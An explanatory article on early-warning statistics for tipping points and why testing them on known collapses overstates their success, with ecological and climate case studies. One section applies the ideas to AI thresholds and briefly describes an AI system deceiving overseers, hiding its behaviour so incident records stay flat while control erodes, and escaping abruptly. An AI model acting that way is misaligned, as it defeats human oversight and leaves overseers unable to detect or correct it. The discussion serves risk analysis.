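# Early-warning signals for AI thresholds: hindsight selection, false alarms and sparse data

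## What is an early-warning signal, and what would it warn of in AI?

An early-warning signal is a statistical pattern in a record of measurements that should appear before a system reaches a tipping point. A tipping point is a value of some slowly changing condition at which the system shifts from its present state to another. Much of the early work came from ecology and climate science. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) traces how the methods spread from there to many other fields. The methods are appealing because most of them need only a record of how the system fluctuates, not a detailed model of it. A few writers have now asked for similar warnings about AI.

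A damaged drone illustrates tipping. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew a four-rotor drone with increasing amounts cut off its propeller blades. The drone depends on a feedback controller, software that reads the sensors and adjusts the rotors to keep the drone on its intended path. With 10% of a blade missing, it flew almost exactly like an intact drone. Near 30% it consistently lost control. The rotor speeds began to oscillate rapidly and unstably, and the drone shot upwards. In demanding conditions it occasionally lost control at 15%. Blade damage is the slowly changing condition, and about 30% is the tipping point. The small fluctuations in rotor speed had already begun to change at 10%, when the flight path still looked normal.

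### Critical slowing down

A system in a stable state tends to return to that state after a disturbance. Dakos and colleagues compare it to a ball in a well. When the well is steep, the ball returns quickly after a push. As the system nears a tipping point, the well becomes shallower, so the pull on the ball weakens and it takes longer to return. Researchers call this slower recovery critical slowing down.

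The simplest model of it is a single equation:

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here x is the distance from the resting state, λ is the strength of the pull back towards it, and σ dW is a stream of small random kicks of typical size σ. Without further kicks, a disturbance shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt), so recovery slows as λ falls towards zero, the value it reaches at the tipping point.

Researchers usually can't observe λ directly, but they can measure its effects on the autocorrelation and variance of x. If they record x at intervals of Δt, each observation equals the previous one multiplied by exp(−λΔt), plus new noise. That factor is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each observation and the one before it. The kicks add variance at a rate of σ², and the pull removes it at a rate of 2λ times the current variance, so the variance settles at σ²/(2λ).

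If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 and Δt is 1, the autocorrelation rises from exp(−1), or 0.37, to exp(−0.1), or 0.90. The variance rises from 0.5σ² to 5σ². The time a disturbance takes to shrink by half rises from about 0.7 time units to about 7.

Variance depends on the kick size σ, but autocorrelation does not. Rougher surroundings can therefore raise the variance even when the system recovers as quickly as before (doubling σ quadruples the variance), so researchers usually look at both. Autocorrelation also cannot exceed 1, and *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (2026), a set of guidelines for monitoring automatic controllers, prefers it because it is bounded and behaves consistently.

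How early the autocorrelation rises depends on how λ falls. In the fold, the standard model of tipping, the state obeys dx/dt = μ − x², where μ is the distance left to the tipping point. The resting state is √μ, and λ equals 2√μ. If the system starts at μ = 0.25, λ is initially 1. Halfway to the tipping point, λ is still 0.71 and the autocorrelation has only reached 0.49. The autocorrelation reaches 0.90 when 99% of the distance is gone. An analyst who waits for a large rise before raising the alarm may have very little lead time, which is the time between the alarm and the transition.

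Some abrupt changes involve no slowdown. Dakos and colleagues distinguish the case above, in which a changing condition makes the present state unstable, from two others. In one, a large random shock throws the system out of a state that was still stable, usually without warning. In the other, a condition changes so fast that the system fails to keep up with its moving resting state, and this sometimes gives a signal. The same signals also appear before smooth, gradual transitions that are not tipping points.

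### From a record to an alarm

To compute an indicator, the analyst first detrends the record by subtracting its slow drift. Otherwise, a steady climb would make neighbouring observations resemble each other and raise the autocorrelation for reasons unrelated to recovery. The analyst then computes the autocorrelation or variance within a window, say the first 50 observations, moves the window forward one observation and repeats, dating each result to the end of its window.

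The choice of detrending method and window can affect the result. A smoothing curve fitted to the whole record uses observations from after the supposed alarm, which a person watching live would not have. *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* recommends a trailing moving average, which uses only past values. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026), a study of honeybee colonies, used a window that expands from a fixed start, because results from a sliding window can depend on its length. Global Tipping Points (2023), a reference report on tipping in climate and society, advises repeating the analysis with several detrending methods and window lengths to check whether the rise still appears.

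Kendall's tau then measures how consistently the indicator rises. It is the number of pairs of values in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, five successive autocorrelations of 0.40, 0.45, 0.43, 0.52 and 0.60 form ten pairs, nine rising and one falling, so tau is 0.8. Tau is 1 if every value is higher than the one before it, and −1 if every value is lower. An alarm rule might require tau to stay above 0.7.

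Any such rule has four possible outcomes. An alarm before a transition is a hit, and a transition without an alarm is a miss. When no transition is on the way, an alarm is a false alarm and the absence of one is a correct silence. Sensitivity is the share of transitions that the rule catches, and specificity is the share of uneventful cases in which it stays silent. If 10 of 50 monitored systems undergo a transition, and the rule raises an alarm for 8 of those 10 and for 10 of the other 40, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 75%.

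Lowering the cutoff for an alarm raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so either figure is easy to inflate on its own. Researchers therefore often try every cutoff and plot the share of transitions detected against the share of non-transitions that trigger false alarms. The area under that curve, the AUC, equals the chance that the indicator ranks a random transition case above a random non-transition case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

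In the drone experiment, Van Beers and colleagues computed the lag-1 autocorrelation of detrended rotor speeds in 247 flights with 0%, 10% or 15% blade damage. The chance that a damaged drone gave a higher value than an intact one was 0.76 at 15% damage and 0.59 at 10%. The average shift was statistically clear at both levels, but for judging a single flight, 0.59 is not much better than chance (0.5), even though the team could fly the drone as often as it liked and had a well-chosen variable to measure.

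The signal also did not show how much more damage the drone could take. A similar drone with different control software could still hover at 55% damage. The indicator is only meaningful when compared with a record of normal behaviour, and if the machine is already close to its tipping point in normal operation, it may tip before the indicator has visibly changed.

Proverbio and colleagues ask three questions that help in assessing any early-warning claim. The first is dynamical plausibility, or whether the system can undergo the kind of transition that slowing down precedes. The second is detectability, or whether the slowing can be recovered from the available measurements. The third is predictive utility, or whether an alarm gives specific and timely information about what follows, beyond what the system's ordinary state shows. A signal can pass one test and fail the next. In their honeybee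 work, the models produced slowing down, but the indicators were poor at identifying the hives that later collapsed.

Researchers need evidence that tipping is dynamically plausible before they rely on an early-warning indicator, and the indicator itself cannot provide it. Global Tipping Points calls for independent evidence from theory, models or the distant past. Whether AI can tip depends heavily on what someone means by a threshold.

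### Four things called an AI threshold

AI developers use "capability threshold" to mean a level of ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards. People choose that level, and a model need not change abruptly when it reaches it. A forecast of the model's abilities would help predict when it will reach the threshold. Slowing-down theory, which concerns how systems recover from small disturbances, does not apply to this kind of threshold.

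Another use refers to a sudden gain in one ability, where one model fails at a task and its successor manages it. Successive models are separate objects, and a new one does not recover from a disturbance to the old one, so λ has no obvious meaning across generations. A single training run is a better candidate because one network changes step by step under noisy updates. It therefore has a state, disturbances and conditions that change during training. The theory could apply if the gain comes from a loss of stability.

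Calling such jumps phase transitions doesn't imply that warning signs will precede them. In *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, Hagstrom and Levin (2021) point out that abrupt, or first-order, phase transitions have no precursors in the standard equilibrium theory. The transition happens when another well becomes deeper than the one the system is in, and the shape of the present well doesn't change at that point. Warning signs appear only if the system stays in its old state until its original well disappears, at what physicists call a spinodal point. An abrupt jump can therefore follow a long warning or come with none.

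A threshold can also mean a lasting change in the pace of progress, for instance because AI systems take over much of the work of AI research. The theory would apply if shortages of staff, chips or data normally bring a burst of progress back to some usual rate, and this effect weakens as AI does more of the research. Bursts and lulls would then last longer as the change approached. But if progress accelerates with no usual rate to return to, there is no recovery to measure, and the problem becomes the more ordinary one of detecting a break in a trend.

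The last meaning is a loss of control over AI systems. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. In theory, this is the closest match to the drone, because oversight is a feedback loop in which people notice and correct unwanted behaviour, and the system returns to the behaviour they authorised. If each correction took longer than the one before, that would be slowing down in a fairly literal sense.

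Losing control of a drone is less like losing control of an AI system than the shared phrase suggests. Van Beers and colleagues use "loss of control" in the engineering sense, to mean instability in a feedback loop, and a drone cannot conceal its rotor speeds. RAND, however, lists deception among the warning signs that researchers have already identified in advanced models. If a system hid its behaviour, recorded incidents could stay flat while control weakened. A single abrupt escape would resemble the large shock described earlier, which can happen without any slowing down beforehand. The theory is therefore much more plausible for a gradual erosion of oversight than for a sudden break.

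### Who has proposed looking for such signals

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how AI could lead to existential catastrophe through gradual erosion. It defines such a catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe happens abruptly, typically because of a misaligned superintelligence. Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions from AI build up and interact, and society becomes less resilient until some triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

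She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, after manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and the loss of rights have each weakened society for years. An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents causes blackouts, market crashes, unrest and eventually wars, because the institutions that might have contained the damage no longer can.

The structure closely resembles the ball in the shallow well, and Kasirzadeh cites the ecological literature on critical thresholds. She discusses warning signals when answering the objection that the accumulation of many small harms is too complex to track or predict. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build monitoring, which would follow critical thresholds, measure how harms compound and identify early-warning signals of destabilisation. For governance, she suggests a network of bodies that each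 watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators track systemic risk.

Kasirzadeh calls for research but does not yet offer a method. She never mentions critical slowing down or any particular statistic, and she does not name a quantity that someone could record every week and detrend. A footnote lists identifying early-warning signals among the open questions. So far, the evidence that society can tip in this way is mostly a thought experiment. Simulating the feedbacks, as she proposes, is probably the right next step, because a credible simulation would give direct evidence on whether such tipping is dynamically plausible.

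*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) takes a more mathematical approach. In its toy model, an AI system rests in a safe state until a parameter α, which might represent computing power or the intensity of attacks on the system's safeguards, crosses a critical value and the state jumps. Perrier recommends finding such parameters and keeping them away from the critical value. This is closer to a safety limit than to an early-warning signal, because it requires knowing where the danger lies, and slowing-down methods are meant to work without that knowledge. The paper contains no data, and its working equation matches the described behaviour poorly. The potential x³ − αx has no stable state when α is negative and gains one as α rises past zero, whereas the model describes a safe state disappearing.

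The most concrete work concerns physical machines. Van Beers and colleagues suggest that their indicator could extend to reactors, aircraft and self-driving cars. These systems have a fixed task, a known normal state and fast sensors, but a general-purpose model with growing abilities has none of these in as clear a form. Global Tipping Points' *Predicting tipping points* (2023) also applies slowing-down methods to technological change, using the shift to electric vehicles as its case.

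The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* instead borrows Indications and Warning, a method from the intelligence community. Analysts decide in advance which observable developments would suggest that a threat is approaching, then watch for them. The method doesn't require a long record of fluctuations or an assumption about a restoring pull. But analysts must think of the right developments beforehand, whereas a working slowing-down signal could in principle warn of a failure whose cause nobody had foreseen.

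## Why does testing a signal on known transitions overstate its success?

Researchers can seldom push a lake, an ice sheet or a climate over a tipping point, so many test warning signals on transitions already in the record. These tests show how often the signal came before those transitions. But someone monitoring a system in real time needs to know how often a transition follows the signal. These two rates can differ greatly, and mistaking one for the other is known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

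### From a courtroom to a warning signal

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) introduces the problem with *People v. Collins*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1968. A mathematics instructor had testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. The defendant matched it, and the lower courts found him guilty, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision.

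The testimony gave the probability of a match if the defendant was innocent. The court needed the probability that he was innocent, given the match. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(innocent | match) = P(match | innocent) × P(innocent) / P(match)

Suppose 12 million people could have committed a crime, nothing else singles any of them out, and an innocent person has a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the evidence. We would expect about two people to match, the culprit and one innocent person, so a defendant who matches has about a one in two chance of being innocent. The match is strong evidence, since it raises the probability of guilt from 1 in 12 million to about one half, but that is nowhere near enough to convict.

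Researchers can make the same mistake with warning signals. In the earlier example, 10 of the 50 monitored systems underwent a transition. The rule raised an alarm for 8 of those 10, so a researcher who studied only the transitions would report 80% success. But it also raised an alarm for 10 of the 40 systems that had no transition, so only 8 of its 18 alarms, or 44%, came before a transition. The researcher would miss the 10 false alarms without studying the systems where they occurred.

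*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that stock market variability rose before every known crash it covers. It also reports that variability rose strongly seven times during less famous bull runs without a crash following.

Leaving out records without a collapse hides false alarms, but Boettiger and Hastings point out that selecting for collapse also changes what the remaining records look like. Analysts usually reason that a steady rise in autocorrelation would be unlikely in a stable system, so a system that shows one is probably losing stability. Boettiger (2012), in *Talking points*, identifies this as the prosecutor's argument, which infers guilt because the evidence would be unlikely if the defendant were innocent. Some stable systems collapse by chance. Even if only a tiny share of stable systems do, they may make up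 a large share of the recorded collapses.

### 266 collapses by chance

To find out what such collapses look like, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population of n individuals with these rates of birth and death:

b(n) = Kn² / (n² + h²)

d(n) = en + a

Births rise steeply while the population is small, because individuals do better in company, and level off as it grows. Deaths are proportional to n, plus a constant a that could represent harvesting. In the example the preprint plots, K is 500, h is 200, e is 0.5 and a is 180. Births then balance deaths at about 504 individuals and again at about 250. Between those values births exceed deaths, so the population tends to recover towards 504, the bottom of the well. Below 250, the rim of the well, deaths exceed births and the population dies out.

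Raising the death rate far enough would bring the two points together and make the well disappear. Slowing down precedes this kind of tipping. Boettiger and Hastings instead held every parameter constant, so no run was approaching a tipping point, and a reliable signal should not have given a warning.

Random births and deaths still make the population fluctuate around its resting state. The variance of these fluctuations is roughly σ²/(2λ), where σ² is the number of births and deaths per unit of time, about 864 near the resting state, and λ is about 0.27. This gives a variance of around 1,600 and a standard deviation of around 40, so a collapse requires a fall of more than six standard deviations, which is rare but happened in 266 runs.

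The preprint gives the number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. The figure of 20,000 is very probably right, because the preprint's introduction puts chance collapses at 1% of simulations, which fits 266 out of 20,000 (1.3%) and not 266 out of 1,000 (27%). The code for a follow-up on the same model, which Boettiger (2013) published as *Prosecutor Fallacy As Large Deviations*, runs 20 batches of 1,000, so 1,000 may be the size of one batch.

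For each collapsed run, Boettiger and Hastings took 500 observations from just before the collapse, ending while the population was still above the threshold of 250. They computed variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window half as long as that stretch, then calculated Kendall's tau for each indicator. They did the same for a random sample of runs not selected for collapse. Both groups came from the same equations with the same constant parameters.

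The two groups nevertheless looked different. Among the collapsed runs, tau shifted towards positive values for both variance and autocorrelation, and many had values well above those of the unselected runs. An analyst who knew only these 266 records might well have concluded that the signals work. The bias also appeared in a second model, in which the population moves between two stable sizes instead of dying out, so it does not depend on the details of the first model.

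### How bad luck imitates slowing down

A population that has fallen below 504 is more likely to rise at the next step than to fall further. To reach 250, it has to fall repeatedly before the pull brings it back, so the runs that reach 250 generally do so quickly. Each observation during that fall lies close to the one before it, on the same side of the average, which raises the autocorrelation. The observations also lie unusually far from the average, which raises the variance.

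The sliding window then turns this one event into a trend, because early windows contain only ordinary fluctuations and later windows contain more and more of the fall.

Suppose a window holds 250 observations with a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.4. The window then moves forward until its last 25 observations average four standard deviations below the rest, though they fluctuate in the same way as before. The window's variance rises to about 2.4 and its autocorrelation to about 0.75. If the record ended there, both indicators would show a convincing rise, even though the pull back to the resting state had not changed.

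A chance collapse can look like slowing down only if the analyst samples often enough to see the fall. In *prosecutor's fallacy initial look*, Boettiger (2012) describes a first attempt in which 129 of 1,000 runs collapsed by chance. The tau values for variance looked much the same in the collapsed and surviving runs, ranging from −1 to 1 in both groups. He then sampled much more finely, every tenth of a time unit, as recorded in *finer sampling in prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger, 2012). A fall that happens between two observations doesn't appear in the data, and one that takes up only a small part of the window barely changes the indicators. The size of the bias in any historical collection therefore depends on how densely it was sampled. Denser data makes genuine slowing down easier to measure, but it also makes analysts more likely to mistake a chance collapse for it.

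### But the systems did collapse

Boettiger and Hastings argue that the 266 populations were not likely to collapse at the moment of the forecast, because there was still a strong pull back to their original state. Most populations in the same position would have recovered, and so would be missing from the sample. The fact that all 266 died out, whatever the cause, therefore doesn't show that the signal was correct.

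Based on the birth and death rates, a population of 375, roughly halfway down, has about a 1 in 500 chance of reaching 250 before returning to 504. At 300, the chance is still only about 13%, so an alarm at either point would usually be false.

Their answer is weaker for the last few observations before the collapse. A population of 255 individuals goes on to reach 250 in almost nine cases out of ten, so an alarm at that point would usually be right, but a head count would give the same warning. In their honeybee study, Proverbio and colleagues asked whether an indicator adds anything to what the system's ordinary state already shows. Here it adds very little.

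According to Boettiger and Hastings's *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), the ecologist John Drake drew a more optimistic conclusion in *Early warning signals of stochastic switching* (2013), arguing that the bias could be useful. If records look different before a chance transition, perhaps researchers can use the difference to forecast such transitions, which they had thought impossible.

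Boettiger and Hastings tested this by changing their selection rule to pick out any record with a sufficiently large deviation, whether or not a transition followed. They did this for the population model and for the one-equation model of recovery described earlier. The recovery model has only one stable state, so it always returns there after a deviation. With λ held at 5 and σ at 3.5, its standard deviation is about 1.1, and they selected records that fell to −4 or lower.

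They then analysed the 1,500 observations before each large deviation. Tau was again skewed towards positive values in both models. The pattern Drake hoped to use therefore appears before large deviations in a system that cannot tip.

The theory of large deviations, which deals with the probability and form of rare events in random systems, explains why. The expected wait for a deviation of size L grows like exp(L²/σ²), but the time the system takes to move that far once it sets out grows only like log(L/σ). Doubling L from 3σ to 6σ multiplies the first expression by more than 500 billion and increases the second by about 60%. Large deviations are therefore extremely rare but quick when they happen. The system moves outwards about as fast as it returns, so the outward movement, viewed on its own, looks as if something were pulling the system away.

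This also limits the lead time, because the signal begins only once the excursion has begun, and any response has to fit into the same short interval. The signal could still be useful if the system moves slowly by human standards. A chance excursion in an ice sheet, for example, might take centuries.

Boettiger and Hastings have the stronger argument here, though their title claims slightly more than they demonstrate. If someone already knows that a second state exists and roughly where the rim is, a large deviation does make a transition soon more likely. But that forecast depends on knowing where the rim is and where the system is now. A rising tau cannot locate the rim, and it is an indirect way to measure the system's position. Some of the main proponents of warning signals accept the wider point. In *Flickering as an early warning signal*, Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer (2013) write that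 slowing down is not relevant where strong noise moves a system between states far from its tipping point, and that the usual indicators should fail there. They look instead for flickering, where the system jumps back and forth between the two states before settling in the new one.

### Fitting a model, trimming the record, repeating the experiment

Boettiger and Hastings tried one other method on the same 266 collapses, and it raised no false alarms. They fitted an equation for a system that approaches a fold:

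dX = √r (φ(r) − X) dt + σ√φ(r) dB

Here φ(r) is the resting state, dB is random noise, and r sets both the resting state and the strength of the pull towards it. The parameter m describes how r changes over time. It should be negative if the system is heading for a tipping point and about zero if the system is stable. None of the 266 estimates of m differed from zero.

The method is less likely to give a false alarm because it tests for a more specific pattern than a rise. In a fold, the pull toward the resting state weakens as that state shifts, and the noise changes in step with both. A sudden fall after a long stretch of ordinary fluctuations raises the variance but doesn't match that pattern. Boettiger and Hastings warn that the bias could still affect the method despite this result. It also depends on choosing the right equation, which is much easier in a simulation than in an unfamiliar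 system.

A method that never raised an alarm would also pass this test, so sensitivity matters too. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), by the same two researchers, found that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions, and that fitting a model can improve on these indicators.

Cutting the record at the last moment the population was at its resting state would remove the false signal, which comes from the final fall. Doing so requires knowing the resting state, which is 504 in the simulation but unknown in a real record. Earlier data can't establish it either, because the hypothesis under test is that the resting state has been moving.

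Analysts usually remove the steep final section, after the system has crossed the rim. Boettiger and Hastings did the same in their simulations, but the bias remained. Cutting much earlier could discard most of the real signal, because in the fold model most of the rise in autocorrelation comes very late. Someone watching live would not make the cut, because they cannot know which fall is the final one.

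Repeated experiments avoid this problem. An experimenter can start many copies of a system, worsen the conditions in some and keep them constant in others, and then analyse every copy, whether or not it collapses. Records are therefore not selected by outcome, and the experimenter knows which copies were approaching a tipping point. Several teams have done this with laboratory populations and whole lakes, and engineers can do it with drones or repeated training runs of a neural network. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, rates evidence from replicate systems above evidence from observed records alone, and advises treating a signal in a single record as a hypothesis to investigate.

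### The abrupt warmings in Greenland's ice

Climate history happened only once, but it has provided some of the best-known evidence for warning signals. In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (2008), Vasilis Dakos and colleagues examined eight ancient climate shifts and reported that slowing down preceded all of them. They had chosen these eight cases because the climate had shifted. In a notebook entry also titled *prosecutors fallacy*, Boettiger (2012) writes that his work with Hastings began with a suspicion that some of these shifts could have happened by chance. Choosing cases because they shifted could then have made chance shifts look like textbook examples of slowing down.

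Boettiger (2010) applied that paper's significance test for Kendall's tau to a simulated constant environment and found a "significant" trend in almost all the indicators. A likely reason is that neighbouring windows share nearly all their observations, so successive values of the indicator resemble each other and can drift up or down for a long time when nothing is changing. The standard test assumes that these values are independent. This error doesn't depend on how researchers chose the cases, so it would add false alarms even in a complete set of records.

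The possibility of chance transitions is especially serious for the warmings recorded in Greenland ice. Temperatures there rose abruptly more than twenty times during the last ice age, in warmings known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events. If a slow change in conditions destabilised the cold state each time, slowing down should have preceded each warming, but if random fluctuations pushed the climate out of a stable cold state, there was no loss of stability to detect.

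If a falling λ had caused the warmings, variance and autocorrelation should have risen together beforehand. In *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking* (2010), Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen did not find this joint rise in a high-resolution ice core. They concluded that noise had probably caused the events, which would make them very hard to predict.

In 2018 Niklas Boers isolated the faster fluctuations in a Greenland ice core and reported signals before several of the warmings. Clara Hummel, Boers and Martin Rypdal later compared several Greenland cores and called the evidence inconclusive because the signals were not consistent from core to core.

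Chance transitions make positive results of this kind hard to interpret. If noise caused the warmings, some records should still show rising indicators, for the same reason that the 266 simulated populations did. A signal before a few events in one core is therefore roughly what we would expect under either explanation. The absence of a signal is better evidence for chance, but only if the record is good enough that any slowing down would have been visible.

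Extra cores record the same climate at different sites, so a signal that appears in only one may come from local snowfall or from how the laboratory measured that core. But even perfect agreement between cores would not show that a tipping point had been approaching, because a chance fluctuation in the climate would affect every site. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* that such signals have explanations other than a loss of resilience.

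A better use of the cores would be to run the indicators through the whole record, including the long cold periods between warmings, and count every alarm. If alarms were as common in the middle of a cold period as near its end, the alarms before known warmings would be little evidence that the indicators can predict them.

### Choosing the measurement afterwards

In their simulations, Boettiger and Hastings fixed the variable, the window and the indicators in advance, and selected only the cases after the outcome was known. A researcher can also make the mistake of including every case but deciding how to analyse them once the transition dates are known.

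Suppose a lake has three measured variables, and an analyst tries four window lengths and two indicators on each. That gives 24 possible tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 71%. In practice the tests would overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Repeating the analysis with several windows, as Global Tipping Points advises, helps if the analyst reports all the results, but keeping only the best result makes a false positive more likely.

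Some of these choices look reasonable in hindsight. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, show that the usual indicators can show no change before a collapse, even in fairly simple ecological models. When several quantities interact, the slow recovery occurs in one particular combination of them, which mathematicians describe with an eigenvector. For example, the balance between young and adults in a population might recover ever more slowly while the total recovers as fast as before. The slowing would then appear in measurements of the balance but not in counts of the total.

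After a collapse, a researcher can work out which combination of variables mattered and then find the signal in the earlier record. The analysis may be correct and may teach us something about the system, but it is weak evidence that anyone could have seen the collapse coming. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that researchers often learn enough to choose the right measurement only after the collapse.

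Researchers can choose the cutoff for an alarm in the same way. When Lindegren, Dakos and colleagues (2012) compared several methods in *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts*, they found no predefined reference levels for judging indicators of slowing down, so they raised an alarm when an indicator left the 95% range of its own earlier values. They more or less concede that this rule is somewhat arbitrary, but researchers can write it down, together with the variable and the window, before they know the outcome.

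## How often do the signals fail when the outcome is not known in advance?

Most tests that include records in which nothing happened have used data from lakes and seas, which monitoring programmes have collected for decades. The signals have performed much worse on these data than in simulations.

### Lakes, seas and their wildlife

Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?*, collected 126 abundance records from British lakes and the North Sea, without selecting for collapses. The records covered 55 kinds of organism, from plankton to seabirds, and lasted 39 years on average. In each one, Burthe and colleagues looked for turning points, where the smoothed long-term trend changed significantly, and for significant rises in variance or autocorrelation. They then checked how often the two occurred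 together.

| | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point with a warning | 16 | 19 |
| Turning point without a warning | about 64 | about 61 |
| Warning without a turning point | about 90 | about 72 |

Variance detected about 20% of the turning points, and about 15% of its alarms were right. Autocorrelation did slightly better, at 24% and 21%. The two indicators put 43% of the records in different categories. The count leaves out cases where an indicator correctly gave no alarm, so we can't calculate either indicator's specificity or tell whether it beats an alarm that fires at random.

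A defender of the theory could reply that a turning point need not be a tipping point. A fish population may start to decline because its food has become scarcer, without any loss of stability. Burthe and colleagues chose the broad definition because models also show the signals before some harmless transitions, but that doesn't mean a signal should precede every change of trend. They also filled gaps in 85 of the records by interpolation, which raises the autocorrelation because each interpolated value lies between its neighbours. If the gaps became more or less common over the years, this could create a trend in autocorrelation or hide one. The study is therefore a weak test of slowing-down theory, but a better test of what happens when someone applies the indicators to ordinary monitoring data without first asking whether the system can tip.

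O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, first checked whether critical transitions had occurred. They took plankton records from nine lakes and treated the plant and animal plankton in each as separate cases, 18 in all. To count as a critical transition, a case had to show an abrupt shift over time, a matching break when they plotted plankton against environmental conditions, and evidence of two distinct states. Only four cases qualified. None was from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where earlier research had listed a major shift.

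They then cut the records off before each transition and tested the indicators on 44 series that were approaching one and 242 that were not. Most indicators did no better than chance. Indicators that combined several kinds of plankton did slightly better than those that used only one, and a recent machine-learning model performed poorly.

O'Brien and colleagues tried several ways of removing trends and seasons, and kept the ones that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes with transitions. Someone monitoring a lake live couldn't do that, and would probably get worse results. However, all 286 series come from nine lakes, so they are far from independent, and observation alone can't confirm that the four transitions were tipping points. Even so, the study makes it hard to blame the signals' poor record entirely on researchers testing them on the wrong kind of change.

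In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell and colleagues (2016) tested four indicators under even more favorable conditions, using five freshwater ecosystems that had undergone sudden, lasting transitions with well-understood causes. Because every system had tipped, the study could reveal missed transitions but not false alarms. According to Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University, the indicators appeared in some cases but were ambiguous.

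Studies of Arctic sea ice have reported both kinds of failure, misses and false alarms. *A recent tipping point in the Arctic sea-ice cover* (2012) proposed that the ice had passed a tipping point in 2007, but found no consistent sign of critical slowing down beforehand. If anything, the ice had seemed to grow more stable over the previous decade. The indicators jumped in 2007, at the same time as the retreat they were supposed to precede. This may not be a true miss, because the proposed change was the appearance of a new state, and the old state need not have become less stable first. Till Wagner and Ian Eisenman reported the opposite failure in *False alarms: How early warning signals falsely predict abrupt sea ice loss* (2015).

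### Ten beehives

The honeybee study by Proverbio and colleagues is small, but it had a comparison group from the start. In 2018, researchers in northern Italy set up two groups of five hives about 4 km apart. They left one group untreated, which let a parasitic mite infest it, and treated the other to keep mites at negligible levels. Four of the five infested colonies collapsed, while all five treated colonies survived.

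Probes recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. Bees hold their hive near 35 °C in summer, so a weakening colony might control its temperature less well. Proverbio and colleagues calculated each indicator for each date using only data available by then, and used Kendall's tau to measure its trend. They also tested the mean temperature, treating a steady fall as a warning.

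| | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The daily minimum temperature, which an earlier study had found promising, scored 0.48 in the 20-minute data. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts. But they often rose in the healthy hives too, so a rise was a poor predictor of which colonies would die.

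The mean did best, plausibly because the colony's average state declines visibly before the collapse. In the models of colony growth that Proverbio and colleagues analysed, the healthy population shrinks steadily towards zero as more foragers die. In a fold, by contrast, the old state can still look fairly healthy when it disappears.

Even the mean was a poor alarm. Proverbio and colleagues picked the cutoff for tau that gave the best trade-off in their own data, and required tau to stay above it for at least five days. In the daily data, this rule raised an alarm in two of the four hives that collapsed and in all six that survived. In the 20-minute data, it raised an alarm in all ten. An AUC of 0.66 is compatible with this because it was calculated from individual readings, so a hive that spent longer above the cutoff counted for more. The alarms in healthy hives tended to come closer to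 the autumn drop in temperature, but the alarm in one treated hive came a month before the drop.

Proverbio and colleagues warn against reading much into AUC values from ten hives, and a rough calculation supports them. If an indicator contained no information, using it to rank five hives against five others would typically give an AUC about 0.19 above or below 0.5 by chance. Every figure in the table is within that range. The data therefore can't establish that the mean is better than guessing, or that variance is worse. They are evidence against any of these indicators being a strong predictor, since one with a true AUC of 0.9 would rarely score close to 0.5, even with so few hives.

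Infestation and collapse almost coincided, and the infested hives all stood in the same place, so even an indicator that had separated the groups perfectly might have been detecting mites or something about the site rather than an approaching collapse.

### When false alarms get a new name

Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) report a far better result in *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*. They analysed 1.67 million attempts at mathematics problems by 9,401 students on an online platform and found warning signals in 88.2% of the students before they stopped practising.

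The dataset contained only students who dropped out, so 88.2% is a sensitivity, and the specificity can't be calculated. The alarm rule was also easy to trigger. It checked six indicators after every problem and fired when any one of them stayed more than two standard deviations from its past average for two problems in a row. The average student solved 178 problems, so the rule had hundreds of chances to fire. It would probably have fired for many students who were not at risk of dropping out, too.

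Saqr and colleagues checked for false alarms. They took the students whose warnings all came in the first half of their record and compared each student's average score before and after the warning. The average changed by at least 25% for 77.8% of these 1,021 students. They concluded that most of the apparent false alarms had preceded a major shift in performance. In 58.9% of the cases, the student had improved.

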